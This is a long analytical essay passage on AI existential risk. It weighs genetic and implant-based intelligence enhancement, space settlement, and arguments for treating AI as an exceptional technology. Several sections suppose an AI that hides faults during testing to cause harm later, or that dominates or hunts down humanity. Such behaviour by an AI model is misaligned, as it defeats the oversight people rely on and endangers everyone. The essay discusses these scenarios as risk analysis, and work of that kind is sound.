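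Benson-Tilsen therefore puts his hopes in stronger methods, which he groups with embryo selection under the name "reprogenetics". Making eggs and sperm from stem cells could give parents far more embryos. Laboratories might then select over several rounds, choose individual chromosomes, or make many edits to the same genome. In *FAQ* (2026), which answers the objection that AGI will arrive too soon for any of this to help, he says that existing genetic data are probably good enough and that the remaining problems are in stem-cell biology.

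One respondent to Benson-Tilsen's March 2026 appeal to effective altruists, *New cause area*, feared that selecting for IQ would also produce less sociable people with more mental disorders. Benson-Tilsen replied that the main such link he knew of was a slight positive correlation between IQ and autism, and that other mental disorders tend to be less common among people with high IQs. He cited a genetic study of 269,867 people as evidence. This is reassuring about modest changes but less informative about a gain of 50 points, which would take many children beyond the range in which researchers have much data.

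### Brain implants

Implants could in principle help adults, which would avoid the wait for children to grow up. Elon Musk hopes to upgrade people with the implants his company Neuralink is developing, and some people who worry about AI see implants as a way for humanity to keep pace with AI. *We have to Upgrade*, a forum post, makes this case. Its author expected AGI in three or four years and a loss of human control two or three years after that, and concluded that too few people concerned with AI safety were working on implants.

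Yudkowsky and Soares favour research on implants but reject the idea that implants would let humans keep pace with AI. In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, also on their book's website, they compare an augmented human to a cyborg horse built with the technology of 1908 to compete with the Model T. Such a horse may eventually be possible, but engineers will build fast cars long before then. A screen already delivers information to the brain very efficiently, so a useful implant would have to do something harder, such as connecting new knowledge with a person's existing beliefs and skills. Scientists do not know how the brain stores these. If an implant let somebody control ten computers by thought, an AI could control a million and work thousands of times faster.

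They add that AI researchers might exploit a partial understanding of the brain's "data formats" before biologists could complete it. If so, implant research could speed up the AI it is supposed to protect people from. This risk is lower for genetic selection, because laboratories can select for intelligence without learning how brains produce it.

Musk's goal therefore differs from that of Yudkowsky and Soares, although both involve augmenting people. Someone who wants humans to keep pace with AI can support implants while AI development continues. Yudkowsky and Soares want AI development halted while smarter people work on alignment, and they think the project would be close to hopeless without a halt.

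### Whether enhanced people would arrive in time

One objection to relying on reprogenetics is that a child born today will not be a working scientist for 20 to 25 years. Benson-Tilsen concedes in the *FAQ* that reprogenetics will be "almost totally useless" if AGI comes within 15 years.

He replies that nobody should put the probability of its coming so soon above about 80%. He argues that today's AI systems got most of their abilities by copying what humans had already worked out and written down, and that they remain far behind people at learning from few examples and forming new concepts. He also doubts that AI can greatly speed up the most important AI research, which he thinks depends more on ideas than on programming. This is the part of his case that new developments could most easily weaken, because it becomes less convincing whenever an AI system produces original research.

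He then argues that enhancement is worth speeding up even for people who expect AGI fairly soon. Suppose AGI has a fixed chance of arriving each year, and enhanced people will make the world safe if they have enough time. Making it safe in 40 years instead of 50 prevents a catastrophe only if AGI would have arrived between those dates. With an annual chance of 5%, the probability of this is 0.95⁴⁰ − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 5%. Benson-Tilsen works through annual chances of 5% and 10%. The table below adds a 1% row to represent a fairly effective halt.

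| Annual chance of AGI | AGI within 20 years | No AGI after 40 years | Risk avoided by being ready in year 40 instead of year 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 67% | 6.4 percentage points |
| 5% | 64% | 13% | 5.2 percentage points |
| 10% | 88% | 1.5% | 1.0 percentage point |

As he argues, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be enormously valuable. But the calculation assumes that the enhanced people are certain to succeed. If they had only a one-in-five chance, the benefit at the two higher rates would be about 1 point and 0.2 points.

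The third column matters more for policy. Lowering the annual chance from 5% to 1% raises the probability of reaching year 40 without AGI from 13% to 67%, a far larger effect than bringing enhancement forward by a decade. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares's insistence that the halt come first. Benson-Tilsen agrees that a halt is a top priority, but warns that it will be wasted if nobody uses it to work towards a lasting solution.

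Some critics would prefer to enhance adults, who could start work immediately. Benson-Tilsen says he would probably join such an effort if it were on the scale of the Manhattan Project, but he doubts that enhancing adults would be the faster approach with fewer resources. Geneticists can learn from billions of existing people, while improving adult brains would require new experiments, each taking months or years. Adult brains have lost much of their flexibility, and the skull and the blood-brain barrier make them hard to reach. Animal tests can show whether a treatment is safe but not whether it would make a person better at mathematics.

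People also disagree about how long the genetic methods would take. One commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen's essay on the arguments against enhancement, guessed that it would take about 50 years to produce gains of even 20 or 30 IQ points safely, though he admitted that he had hardly looked into it. Someone replied that spending $200 million to $1 billion might make strong methods technically possible within five or ten years. Even on that estimate, enhanced adults would be unlikely to start work before the 2050s, because the children would have to grow up and few parents would use the technology at first.

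### Whether smarter people would build AI sooner

If clever people tend to go into AI, producing more of them could bring AGI closer. *HIA and X-risk part 2* treats this as the main worry. Benson-Tilsen warns there that he does not believe many of the arguments he lists, at least as he presents them, but that some give him real pause. He also assumes that anyone could use the technology, because he thinks restricting it to morally reliable people would be impractical and wrong. Advocates therefore cannot answer the objection by promising to enhance only people who would work on safety.

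He divides AI research into two types. Large companies scale up methods that already work, which requires a lot of money and computing power. Other researchers look for fundamentally new ideas, sometimes with only an ordinary computer. Making people more intelligent would probably speed up the search for new ideas more, since that search is limited by how well people can think. Governments would also find it harder to control, because they can detect a huge data centre but not a theorist with a laptop.

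Making humans more intelligent might help alignment less than it helps AI capabilities. An engineer trying to make AI more capable can run many experiments, see at once which ones work and combine the results, so thousands of people can usefully work in parallel. Alignment researchers can run fewer useful experiments, because the most serious problems may appear only once AGI exists. Much of their progress consists of ruling out approaches, and each newcomer has to understand why those failed before contributing. A large number of fairly bright people would therefore help capabilities research more, while alignment would depend on a few exceptional people.

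Even if enhancement sped up alignment research and AI development equally, AGI could still come first. For example, if AGI would otherwise take 20 years and alignment 40, doubling the speed of both would cut these times to 10 and 20 years. Enhancement helps in a race only if it speeds up alignment much more than AI development, or if it makes people more willing to stop.

Regulation might also fall behind. Persuading officials and the public takes time and patient explanation more than brilliant ideas, and almost everyone who needs persuading is already alive, so they would not benefit from genetic enhancement. Governments might disagree about who should be allowed to use it, and some might hurry to build AGI because they feared a rival's enhanced population.

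Benson-Tilsen's general answer is that a society which reliably turns intelligence into danger has a deeper problem, and that fixing it would also take intelligence. He questions the sincerity of critics who raise the objection but do not spend their time on the deeper problem, which is unfair to people who think the best response is to restrict AI directly. His better answer is that enhancement would reduce the demand for AGI by offering another route to scientific progress. He presumes this effect would be fairly small, since many people who build AI want money, power or status.

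The objection would be much weaker if a treaty had already closed the large AI projects, because enhanced people could not join them, although the theorist with a laptop would remain a danger. So the plan is more coherent as Yudkowsky and Soares present it, with a halt first, than as a general case for enhancement while AI companies are still racing.

### Intelligence without wisdom

A more basic objection is that enhancement would give people more power to do harm without making them better or wiser. Benson-Tilsen illustrates this with a three-year-old who suddenly gains an adult's strength, which would be disastrous unless the child also gained an adult's self-control. Humanity is already in danger from technology that people develop competently but unwisely, so raising competence alone could make matters worse.

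Another commenter under his essay tried to test this against experience. He reasoned that if his IQ were 145, about 11 million people must be cleverer than him, a figure he later cut to several million. Almost none of them were trying to do anything about the danger from AI, even though it was no longer obscure. He concluded that intelligence has surprisingly little effect on people's ability to see which problems matter most. A reply called this question the writer's "most salient crux", meaning the point most likely to change his mind.

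The evidence is suggestive at best. The argument assumes that the danger is real and that anybody wise would act on it, so a very intelligent person who has considered the arguments and rejected them counts as unwise by definition. Even people who accept the danger may not act on it, because they have families, other vocations, or no idea how to help. But the evidence still gives some reason to doubt Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that augmented researchers would recognise their own mistakes. If that kind of judgement improves only slightly with IQ, there is much less reason to pursue their plan.

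Some people conclude that moral enhancement should accompany cognitive enhancement. A respondent to *New cause area* proposed funding research on increasing empathy and reducing bias, and suggested that a charity might offer free cognitive enhancement only to people who also accepted a moral upgrade. The respondent recognised that somebody would have to decide what counts as moral improvement, which might be paternalistic.

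Asked in the 2023 interview about breeding people to be both friendly and intelligent, Yudkowsky warned that selecting for one trait always changes others, and that trying to make people nicer than anyone has ever been would take them outside the range in which human psychology works normally. He would rather start with people who are already kind. Benson-Tilsen expects wisdom to be harder to raise than intelligence, partly because it is harder to measure. He hopes that if many parents use the technology, some of the resulting children will happen to be wise as well as brilliant.

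These safeguards are quite different, and neither proposal can fully provide both. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a group chosen partly for its altruism, which makes its members less likely to be reckless but leaves a few exceptional people with great influence over the future. Benson-Tilsen wants access for everyone, which spreads that influence widely but gives up control over who becomes more intelligent.

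### How far safety advocates agree

Benson-Tilsen says that nearly everyone whose thinking he trusts on existential risk seems to favour enhancement, but he presumably trusts people partly because they agree with him. In the *FAQ* he claims that many regard enhancement as one of humanity's few real hopes but say so more often in private than in public, which makes the claim hard to check. He also complains that almost nobody works on it, and asks readers whether they would rather be the 3,000th person working on AI safety or the third working to speed up enhancement.

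The replies to his appeal were divided. One effective altruist wrote that the movement should condemn all forms of eugenics, and that repeatedly discussing the subject drove away members of groups who had suffered under it and damaged the movement's work in poor countries. The same person was tired of having to say this every six months, and linked to several earlier arguments about genetic enhancement on the same forum. Another warned that a country that embraced enhancement might come to treat people in a neighbouring country that banned it as inferior.

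Benson-Tilsen answered that he opposed coercion and racism and wanted cheap access for all parents. He also didn't want his own motive to influence their decisions, because a supposed benefit to humanity could become an excuse for pressuring people about which children to have. This precaution is sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with a campaign whose strongest argument is that enhanced children might save the world.

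Other respondents had more practical doubts. One pointed out that removing lead from the environment can raise IQ for less than a dollar a point. Benson-Tilsen welcomed this but said that humanity particularly needs more people of exceptional ability, and that lead can be removed only once. Another respondent wanted to build safe AI first and then use it to develop enhancement quickly and safely. This applies the old argument for developing AI before nanotechnology to enhancement. It appeals to people who think alignment is manageable, but makes no sense to those who think only enhanced people could align AI.

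Many researchers in the field are in the first group. In *More Was Possible* (2025), a critical review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Collier writes that most people working on AI safety expect future systems to resemble present ones closely enough that research done now can be useful. Collier also worries about superintelligence, but she thinks Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends on AI making a sudden leap that would render today's research worthless. Her review does not discuss enhancement, but if she is right, ordinary researchers have a reasonable chance of solving alignment, and there is much less need to wait for enhanced ones.

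The number of projects to enhance human intelligence may depend as much on funding as on belief. In a forum discussion, a critic of Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, claimed that it would not fund any work on intelligence enhancement. The critic based this partly on what other people had said and called some of the argument speculation. According to the critic, the funder had announced only that it was withdrawing from some cause areas, which the critic considered misleading. That wording leaves open whether the funder had ruled out enhancement. The critic blamed fear of bad publicity, and another forum user said that the funder had once supported similar work but had since become more concerned about its image. If they are right, safety advocates who favour enhancement may be more common than the small number of funded projects suggests.

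## Do people who fear AI favour settling space?

Some people who worry about human extinction want humanity to spread to other stars eventually but see no need to hurry. Others want a colony on Mars soon, as insurance against a disaster on Earth, and still others think settlement itself would be dangerous. The best-known arguments for settlement come from Bostrom and Elon Musk, who both fear AI. The case against it rests mainly on arguments about war and suffering that don't depend on AI, although some people who fear AI accept parts of it. All of this evidence comes from individual writers, not from a survey that asked the same people about both AI and space.

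### Why Bostrom saw no hurry

Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that an advanced civilisation could support an enormous number of happy lives on the energy that stars now radiate into empty space. He estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars. If ten billion people could live around each star, every second of delay in settling them would mean losing more than ten trillion potential lives. If people could live as computer simulations, which would use the same energy far more efficiently, the loss would be about 10²⁹ potential lives a second.

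Bostrom concluded from this that utilitarians, who want to maximise total well-being, should put lowering existential risk ahead of developing technology as fast as possible. An accelerationist could use the same argument to support speed, but extinction would lose the whole future rather than just the years of a delay. Bostrom wrote that because galaxies last for billions of years, lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

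He did not show his working, but a usable future of one billion years reproduces the figure. Let *T* be the length of that future, *p* the probability that humanity gets to use it, and Δ the amount by which waiting raises *p*. If every year of the future is equally valuable, a delay of *d* years is worthwhile when

(*p* + Δ)(*T* − *d*) > *pT*, or equivalently *d* < *T*Δ/(*p* + Δ)

The table gives the longest worthwhile delay for a gain of one percentage point, with *T* at one billion years.

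| Chance of a long future rises from | Longest worthwhile delay |
|---|---|
| 99% to 100% | 10 million years |
| 50% to 51% | about 20 million years |
| 9% to 10% | 100 million years |

The more pessimistic a person is about humanity's chances, the longer the delay that improving them by one percentage point would justify, because the same gain is a larger share of a small chance. The delays people argue about are far shorter than that. Waiting 50 years would give up one twenty-millionth of the future. Someone who fears AI can therefore want humanity to settle the whole galaxy and still want to slow down the technology that might get it there soonest.

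The calculation assumes that waiting is safe. Suppose humanity runs a 1-in-10,000 chance of extinction each year, and settlement would remove it. Waiting a century would then add about one percentage point of risk, which cancels the gain. So Bostrom's result doesn't refute people who want to settle space because they think staying on one planet is dangerous, but it does imply that their case should rest on the probability of extinction rather than on lost years.

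Bostrom's patience also depends on counting people who do not yet exist. A person-affecting view is that extinction is bad because of what it does to people who are alive or will live anyway, and that the loss of other possible lives doesn't matter. Bostrom thought there was at least a 1% chance that some people alive in 2003 would survive long enough to benefit from settlement, perhaps through a cure for ageing. A utilitarian with a person-affecting view would have to weigh the risk of catastrophe against the risk that these people would die of old age first, and would want technology to arrive sooner.

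The same moral view favours building superintelligence sooner. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, supposes that people now have 40 years left on average and would have 1,400 if a superintelligence cured ageing. Launching one immediately would raise their life expectancy as long as the chance of its killing everyone was below 97%. He leaves the effects on future generations for later work. People who care mainly about those alive today thus have a reason to hurry both AI and space settlement, while people who give great weight to future generations have a reason to be patient about both. Views on the pace of the two technologies could therefore go together even if no general attitude to technology links them.

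Later writers mostly took up the part of the paper about risk. According to *Astronomical waste*, an encyclopedia-style entry for effective altruists, they now typically use the phrase "astronomical waste" for what would be lost by failing to expand into space, although Bostrom coined it for what is lost through delay.

### Mars as insurance

Musk wants to move faster because he sees a colony as a backup. In 2012 he showed Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, around the factory of his rocket company, SpaceX. According to *The Control Key*, a *Time* magazine feature, Musk told him that a settlement on Mars might preserve human consciousness after a world war, an asteroid strike or the collapse of civilisation. Hassabis replied that the plan would work only if superintelligent machines did not follow the settlers and destroy them there too. Gizmodo, relaying an account in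 *The New York Times*, reports that Musk had not thought of this, was briefly speechless and soon afterwards invested in DeepMind. On that account, his fear of AI began as a worry about his plan for Mars.

Hassabis's objection is strong because distance protects people from some dangers much better than from others. A spacecraft takes months to reach Mars, so a deadly infection on board would probably show itself on the way. Software can reach Mars by radio in minutes. A superintelligence that wanted to prevent humans from ever threatening it would also have a reason to go after the survivors. Joy raised much the same objection to emigration in 2000.

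The value of a space colony as insurance depends on which risks a person fears most. Suppose the chance of extinction over a century is 5% from disasters confined to Earth and 20% from AI that would also reach Mars. If the two risks are independent, the total is 24%. A colony that could survive without Earth would lower it to 20%, while halving the risk from AI without a colony would lower it to 14.5%. Someone who put the risk from AI at only 1% would expect the colony to remove most of the danger, cutting the total from about 6% to 1%.

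Fear of AI therefore weakens the case for Mars as insurance, although it doesn't count against settling Mars for other reasons. Timing weakens the case further, because a colony is a backup only once it can make its own food, medicine, machinery and computer chips, which would probably take decades. People who expect superintelligence within a few years cannot expect the colony to be ready first. Some people who fear AI are still enthusiastic about space. An AI Impacts essay on how society might avoid building AGI, for example, expresses excitement about space settlement and nuclear fusion.

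### Whether settlement is itself dangerous

Bostrom and Musk both assume that humanity would be safer spread over many worlds. In *Why we should think twice about colonizing space*, Torres (2018) concluded that spreading out might instead raise the chance of annihilation. In an academic article the same year, Torres argued this using ideas from international relations and the study of war, and challenged "maxipok", Bostrom's rule that people should maximise the probability of an acceptable outcome, meaning one without an existential catastrophe.

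Torres's argument resembles Thomas Hobbes's account of life without government. When nobody can enforce the peace, even peaceful people have reason to arm themselves, and perhaps to strike first, because they can't be sure what their neighbours will do. Settlers scattered across space would have no common ruler and would be too far apart to establish one. Torres thought the risk of a catastrophic war between them serious enough to call every second of delay in settling space "immensely desirable, and the longer the delay, the better", in a passage quoted in *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018). Bostrom had estimated that each second of delay loses at least ten trillion lives, and recommended patience only because he thought safety mattered even more.

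The political scientist Daniel Deudney also argued in his book *Dark Skies* (2020) that settling space could end in catastrophe. Both he and Torres challenged the assumption, long common in science fiction and among space enthusiasts, that a future in space would be good.

Cirkovic (2018) replied to Torres in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*. He accepted that any plan for humanity's future in space should take the risk of vast suffering seriously, but he called the Hobbesian picture "largely flawed and unpersuasive". He saw a greater danger in people believing it, since they might then delay or prevent human flourishing in space.

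How likely these wars would be depends partly on whether attack or defence is easier. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse say that star systems appear to favour the defender. If so, a colony could feel fairly safe without attacking anyone, and Torres's main argument would be much weaker. This judgement is theoretical, though, because nobody has experience of war between star systems and the weapons do not exist.

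Strong defences would create a different problem, because nobody could stop a colony that was doing something terrible. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) describes three ways a single rogue colony could harm everyone else even if defence is easy. It might waste the resources of whole stars in a race to claim more, create suffering on an astronomical scale, or destroy everything within reach. One way to cause that destruction would be to set off vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of space into a different state that would spread at the speed of light. Physicists do not know whether anyone could trigger it.

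Unlikely failures matter more when there are many colonies. If each of ten million colonies independently had a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong in one of these ways, the expected number of failures would be ten, and the chance of none would be about 1 in 22,000. This is why Forethought considers such failures statistically inevitable. The conclusion follows if the chance per colony is tiny but not zero, and if colonies are independent of one another.

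Others object to settlement because of the suffering it could spread even in peacetime. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Tomasik (2015) argues that settling space would probably increase total suffering even if humans stayed in control of the future. For instance, settlers might make other planets habitable and fill them with wild animals, many of which would have bad lives. He also warns that a superintelligence might have no empathy, so he is wary of both technologies. Yet because many people care deeply about spreading into space, he recommends working to make such a future go well if it happens, rather than opposing their "spacefaring dreams".

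### Who could claim space if AI makes expansion fast

Most of this argument was about the distant future until people began to take seriously the possibility of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research themselves and compress a century of technical progress into a few years. MacAskill and Moorhouse think settlement could follow soon after. The first probes would need to carry only information and enough machinery to build a civilisation on arrival, not people. They calculate that the Sun gives off more than enough energy in a minute to send ten billion one-kilogram probes, one for each galaxy that humanity could reach, at 99% of the speed of light.

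They worry that whoever expands first could keep the gains. Within the solar system, a country or company could turn a temporary lead in technology into a lasting one. Earth catches only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so industry in space could eventually dwarf all industry on Earth. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to Russia, which used better weapons to enlarge its territory 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900 and still benefits from the land. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* similarly concludes that the owner of a Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun, could outmatch any economy on Earth. Beyond the solar system, strong defences would discourage war but also make the first claims permanent.

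They suggest an international agreement not to send settlement probes out of the solar system for the time being, or at least not without wide approval. People could use the delay to decide, with help from superintelligent advisers, how to share what lies beyond the solar system. This delay is much shorter than the one Torres wanted, and its purpose is to make settlement fairer. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* had earlier proposed agreeing in advance on how to allocate property and restrict weapons in space. The options in *How to make the future better* include rules that would take effect only once an intelligence explosion had begun, or once the space economy had grown to 1% of the size of Earth's. A conditional rule may be easier to negotiate, because governments give up nothing today and don't yet know who will be ahead.

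Some people planning for space settlement also want AI delayed. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends that the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040, about ten years later than it would otherwise arrive. Its supplement on space governance suggests requiring every interstellar probe to carry a superintelligent "nightwatchman" that would stop the probe's colony from seizing what belongs to others.

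Forethought developed this into a proposal. The nightwatchman would remain more powerful than anyone in the colony, inspect its industry and computing, and stop any probe from leaving without a copy of it. It would enforce a short universal code against theft, astronomical suffering and the destruction of the universe, and otherwise leave the settlers to govern themselves. Expansion might have to wait until people had chosen the code and understood the dangers it must cover. Forethought admits that a badly chosen code could last indefinitely, and that a fault shared by all the nightwatchmen would endanger every colony at once. Forethought would probably oppose the scheme without strong guarantees that the nightwatchmen would enforce only the code.

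Those guarantees amount to a solution to the alignment problem. Someone who thinks nobody is close to solving it would see the nightwatchman as a way of putting an uncontrollable AI in charge of every star. They would have another reason to be patient about space, because they would want alignment solved before any probe left.

Even people who welcome the plan's caution about AI disagree about who should benefit. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* ranks the future in *AI 2040* among the best 5% of expected futures, but objects that it would turn the wealth people happened to hold before AGI into permanent ownership of galaxies. This dispute assumes that today's property rights would survive superintelligence, which *On owning galaxies* challenges. If they didn't, shares in an AI company would never buy anyone a galaxy, and how to divide space would matter much less than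 whether humans are still in control when the first probes leave.

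## What reasons are given for treating AI differently, and do they hold?

A safety advocate who wants cheap nuclear power, smarter children and eventually cities on other worlds has to explain why AI is an exception. The explanation needs to be strong, because people who opposed nuclear power in the 1970s also thought it was a special case. Safety advocates give several reasons, most of which apply nearly as well to engineered pathogens.

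### Who bears the risk

Yudkowsky and Soares call their reason for treating AI differently "scope". On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they list technologies they publicly champion: nuclear energy, human intelligence augmentation, cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a treatment. They even say that if a mad invention endangers only customers who understand and accept the dangers, the decision belongs to those customers.

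They distinguish gambling with your own life from gambling with the lives of customers, bystanders or the whole species. At each step, more people are at risk and fewer of them have agreed to it. They accept some harm to bystanders if society gains enough, as their example of London's coal showed. But extinction would leave nobody to enjoy the gains or repair the harm, as people in a smoky city still can. They object even more strongly to gambling on superintelligence because the field is immature and, in their view, the odds are awful.

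The probability of a disaster matters as much as its scope. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller realised that an atomic explosion might ignite the air or the oceans. Bostrom recounts in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the bomb laboratory, ordered calculations, which indicated that it would not. The first test, in 1945, confirmed this. The scientists had exposed all of humanity to a possible disaster, but they had good reason to think the chance was close to zero.

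In 1954, the designers of Castle Bravo, an early thermonuclear bomb, expected a yield of 6 megatons and thought 8 was the maximum. The actual yield was 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, says the fallout caused many deaths. Because experts can be confident and wrong, a technology that could cause human extinction needs a much larger margin of safety than a new reactor does. Nobody has a calculation for superintelligence that is even as good as Oppenheimer's for the atomic bomb. But a highly contagious engineered pathogen would need the same margin, so that need is not unique to AI.

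### Repeated bets

Some people who think new technology usually turns out well use the Kelly criterion, a rule for gamblers, to explain why they make an exception for AI. The rule gives the share of their money that gamblers should stake when the odds favour them and they can bet repeatedly.

Suppose each bet pays even odds and the gambler wins with probability *p*. Someone who always stakes a fraction *f* of their money multiplies it by 1 + *f* after a win and by 1 − *f* after a loss. Over many bets, the logarithm of their money grows at an average rate per bet of

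*p* ln(1 + *f*) + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *f*)

This is highest when *f* = 2*p* − 1, so with a 60% chance of winning, the best stake is 20%. The table shows the money after ten such bets, as a multiple of the starting amount. Six wins and four losses is the most likely result.

| Share staked each time | Average after ten bets | After six wins and four losses | Chance of losing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
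| 20% | 1.5 times | 1.2 times | 0% |
| 50% | 2.6 times | 0.7 times | 0% |
| 100% | 6.2 times | 0 | 99.4% |

Staking everything gives by far the best average, but that average comes entirely from the 0.6% chance of winning all ten bets and ending up with 1,024 times the starting money, because the gambler loses everything in every other case.

Most technologies risk only part of what society has. Leaded petrol and thalidomide, a medicine that caused birth defects, did great harm, but society survived both and kept the benefits of its other inventions. If people try ten such technologies, each with an even chance of going well, they will probably get several successes and several failures. But if any failure would kill everyone, the chance of surviving all ten is 1 in 1,024. Even if each technology is 95% safe, the chance is only about 60%.

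Nobody could follow the rule strictly. It treats losing everything as infinitely bad, so anyone who did would refuse any chance of ruin, however tiny, and would have turned down the first vaccines. The rule supports treating AI differently only for people who think the chance of catastrophe is large enough to take seriously, and their main disagreement with everyone else is over whether it is.

The rule also assumes that gamblers who decline a bet keep their money, but humanity might suffer large losses even without AI. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20% but thought that without AI there was a better-than-even chance of death or severe decline within a century. On those figures, refusing to build AI is also a large bet. Alexander did not conclude that AI should go faster,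 because short, well-designed pauses might lower the risk from AI without adding much to the other risks.

Another difficulty is that AI research consists of many bets. A new chatbot risks little, and a gambler following the Kelly criterion would raise the stakes gradually after winning earlier bets. This approach would suit AI well if developers could tell in advance which system would put everything at stake.

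### Trial and error

Engineers usually learn to make a technology safe by watching it fail. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, the economist says that people should generally wait until a problem appears in a substantial form before working on it, partly because they will have more resources by then. He accepts there could be exceptions and thinks the debate is mostly about whether AI is one.

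Safety advocates think AI is different from other technologies because the first serious failure might kill everyone and because failures could be hard to detect. An AI that understood its situation might behave well during testing so that it could cause harm later, which a faulty nuclear reactor can't do.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a new system has a dangerous fault. If a test would reveal the fault nine times in ten, passing the test lowers that chance to 9%. If the system can recognise the test and hide the fault 19 times in 20, passing lowers the chance only to 49%, so the developer learns almost nothing from the test.

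More optimistic people reply that weaker systems fail often and in public, so developers and governments can learn from the failures. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* reports the philosopher's view that gradual progress would make the danger visible, because people close to the threshold could look at what existing systems can already do. People might still learn the wrong lesson, since a system too weak to take over has never had the chance to show whether it would. The most important disagreement here is probably over how much people can learn from weaker systems, and it is partly about how sudden progress will be.

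Engineered pathogens and self-copying nanomachines could also leave people no chance to learn by trial and error. A mistake in embryo editing could be terrible for a child and its family, but doctors elsewhere could still learn from it.

### Agents and tools

A tool does harm when it breaks or somebody misuses it, but an agent has its own goals and can work around the precautions people take against it. Collier reports that safety advocates still widely agree that a superintelligence would be able and inclined to dominate the world, although they disagree more about whether humans would then go extinct. If the advocates are right, ordinary engineering margins offer little protection, because margins large enough for every accident may not be enough against a system that studies the safeguards.

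Animal breeding gives one reason to doubt this. In a forum discussion of Hanson's (2025) book review, *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, a commenter quotes the writer Maarten Boudry, who points out that dogs evolved to be gentle because people controlled their breeding. People also decide which AI systems to develop and release, and they select against aggression. On this view, AI is still domesticated and would become feral only if it escaped that control.

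The comparison with dog breeding is reassuring about AI systems whose behaviour people can observe and whose successors people design, but less so if AI systems take over the design work or learn to look friendly. Breeders who judged dogs only by their behaviour at shows might get dogs that behaved well there but not necessarily elsewhere.

Nielsen thinks control gets too much attention. Even a perfectly obedient superintelligence could do enormous damage if it obeyed Vladimir Putin or Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to acquire weapons capable of killing nearly everyone. He worries about how much power the system gives its user or itself. This is an equally good reason to fear AI but a weaker reason to treat it as unique, because other technologies confer power too.

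### Attack, defence and the order of inventions

Nielsen uses "recipe for ruin" to mean a simple, cheap method that a small group could follow to do catastrophic harm. Nobody knows of one today, but he thinks people will probably discover one if science continues under present institutions, and that superintelligence would make this happen sooner. Whether a method counts as a recipe for ruin depends on what else exists. For example, a germ that would devastate one population may be harmless to another that is already immune. Some recipes might work against any defence, in which case people could protect themselves only by not developing the science that leads to them.

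In Nielsen's experience, people who worry about existential risk from superintelligence also tend to feel that somebody will eventually find a recipe for ruin, while people who don't feel this tend to dismiss existential risk in general. He suspects that this reflects training, since physicists and chemists have a sense of how much power is hidden in matter and many economists do not. This is only his impression, but it suggests that a belief about nature could link fear of AI with fear of other powerful inventions, even in people who have no general dislike of technology.

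If methods of attack may advance faster than defences, it makes sense to develop the defences first. Bostrom proposed this in 2002 and called it differential technological development. He doubted that governments could completely ban anything with large commercial potential, but thought they could influence when technologies arrived. Even someone who believes that every possible technology will eventually exist can prefer to have the vaccine before the plague. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom advises scientists to work on monitoring disease outbreaks and to avoid work on enriching uranium with lasers, which could make bombs easier to build.

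Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has a related programme called d/acc, which favours technologies that defend people and also decentralise power. In 2002, Bostrom listed surveillance among the technologies that reduce risk, because it helps to enforce rules. Cameras that report to a central authority might prevent an attack, but they would fit badly with d/acc because they concentrate power.

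Both programmes depend on telling protective technologies from dangerous ones before anyone has built them. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, gives examples where thoughtful people disagree:

- A missile shield looks defensive, but a country that feels safe behind one may be more willing to strike first.
- The ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack can devastate another country, yet its purpose is to deter anyone from attacking.
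- Brain implants might help people keep up with AI, or help companies and governments to dominate them.
- Vaccines are mostly protective, but an attacker could vaccinate its own side before releasing a disease.
- Geoengineering might limit climate change, or might disrupt the Indian monsoon and with it the food supply of a large part of the world.

Bostrom's 2002 paper counted superintelligence as worth promoting early because of the risks of nanotechnology, and Nielsen suspects that few people would agree today. He wonders whether people simply classify technologies as dangerous when the public is worried about them. He recommends reassessing each technology regularly and getting independent opinions from varied sources. He also thinks Bostrom gave up on bans too quickly, since the locks on a house are useful even if they won't stop a determined burglar.

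Differential development lets people oppose superintelligence and support vaccines on the same principle. As Nielsen notes, it also assumes that the solution to the problems technology causes is more technology. Its supporters share that assumption with people who want almost no limits on progress. Someone who objects to the growing power of technologists in general would not find the policy much of a compromise.

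### The same tests for six technologies

The table shows whether each of the five reasons applies to AI and to five other technologies. The entries are judgements based on the arguments so far, and experts would dispute some of them.

| Technology | Could a failure kill nearly everyone? | Is it hard to limit the stake? | Would people lose the chance to learn from failure? | Does it involve agents with their own goals? | Could attack outpace defence? |
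|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI (superintelligence) | Yes | Yes, if it can copy itself and spread | Yes, for the most capable systems | Yes | Possibly, though AI helps both sides |
| Engineered pathogens | Possibly | Yes, after a release | Partly, since small outbreaks give lessons | No | Probably |
| Molecular nanotechnology | Possibly, if it works | Yes, for machines that copy themselves | Yes, for machines that copy themselves | No | Probably, at first |
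| Human intelligence augmentation | Only through what people do with it | No | No, but lessons take decades | Yes, human ones | Unclear |
| Space settlement | Possibly, through war | Not at first, but later yes | Partly, since distant colonies are out of reach | Yes, the settlers | Perhaps not between stars |
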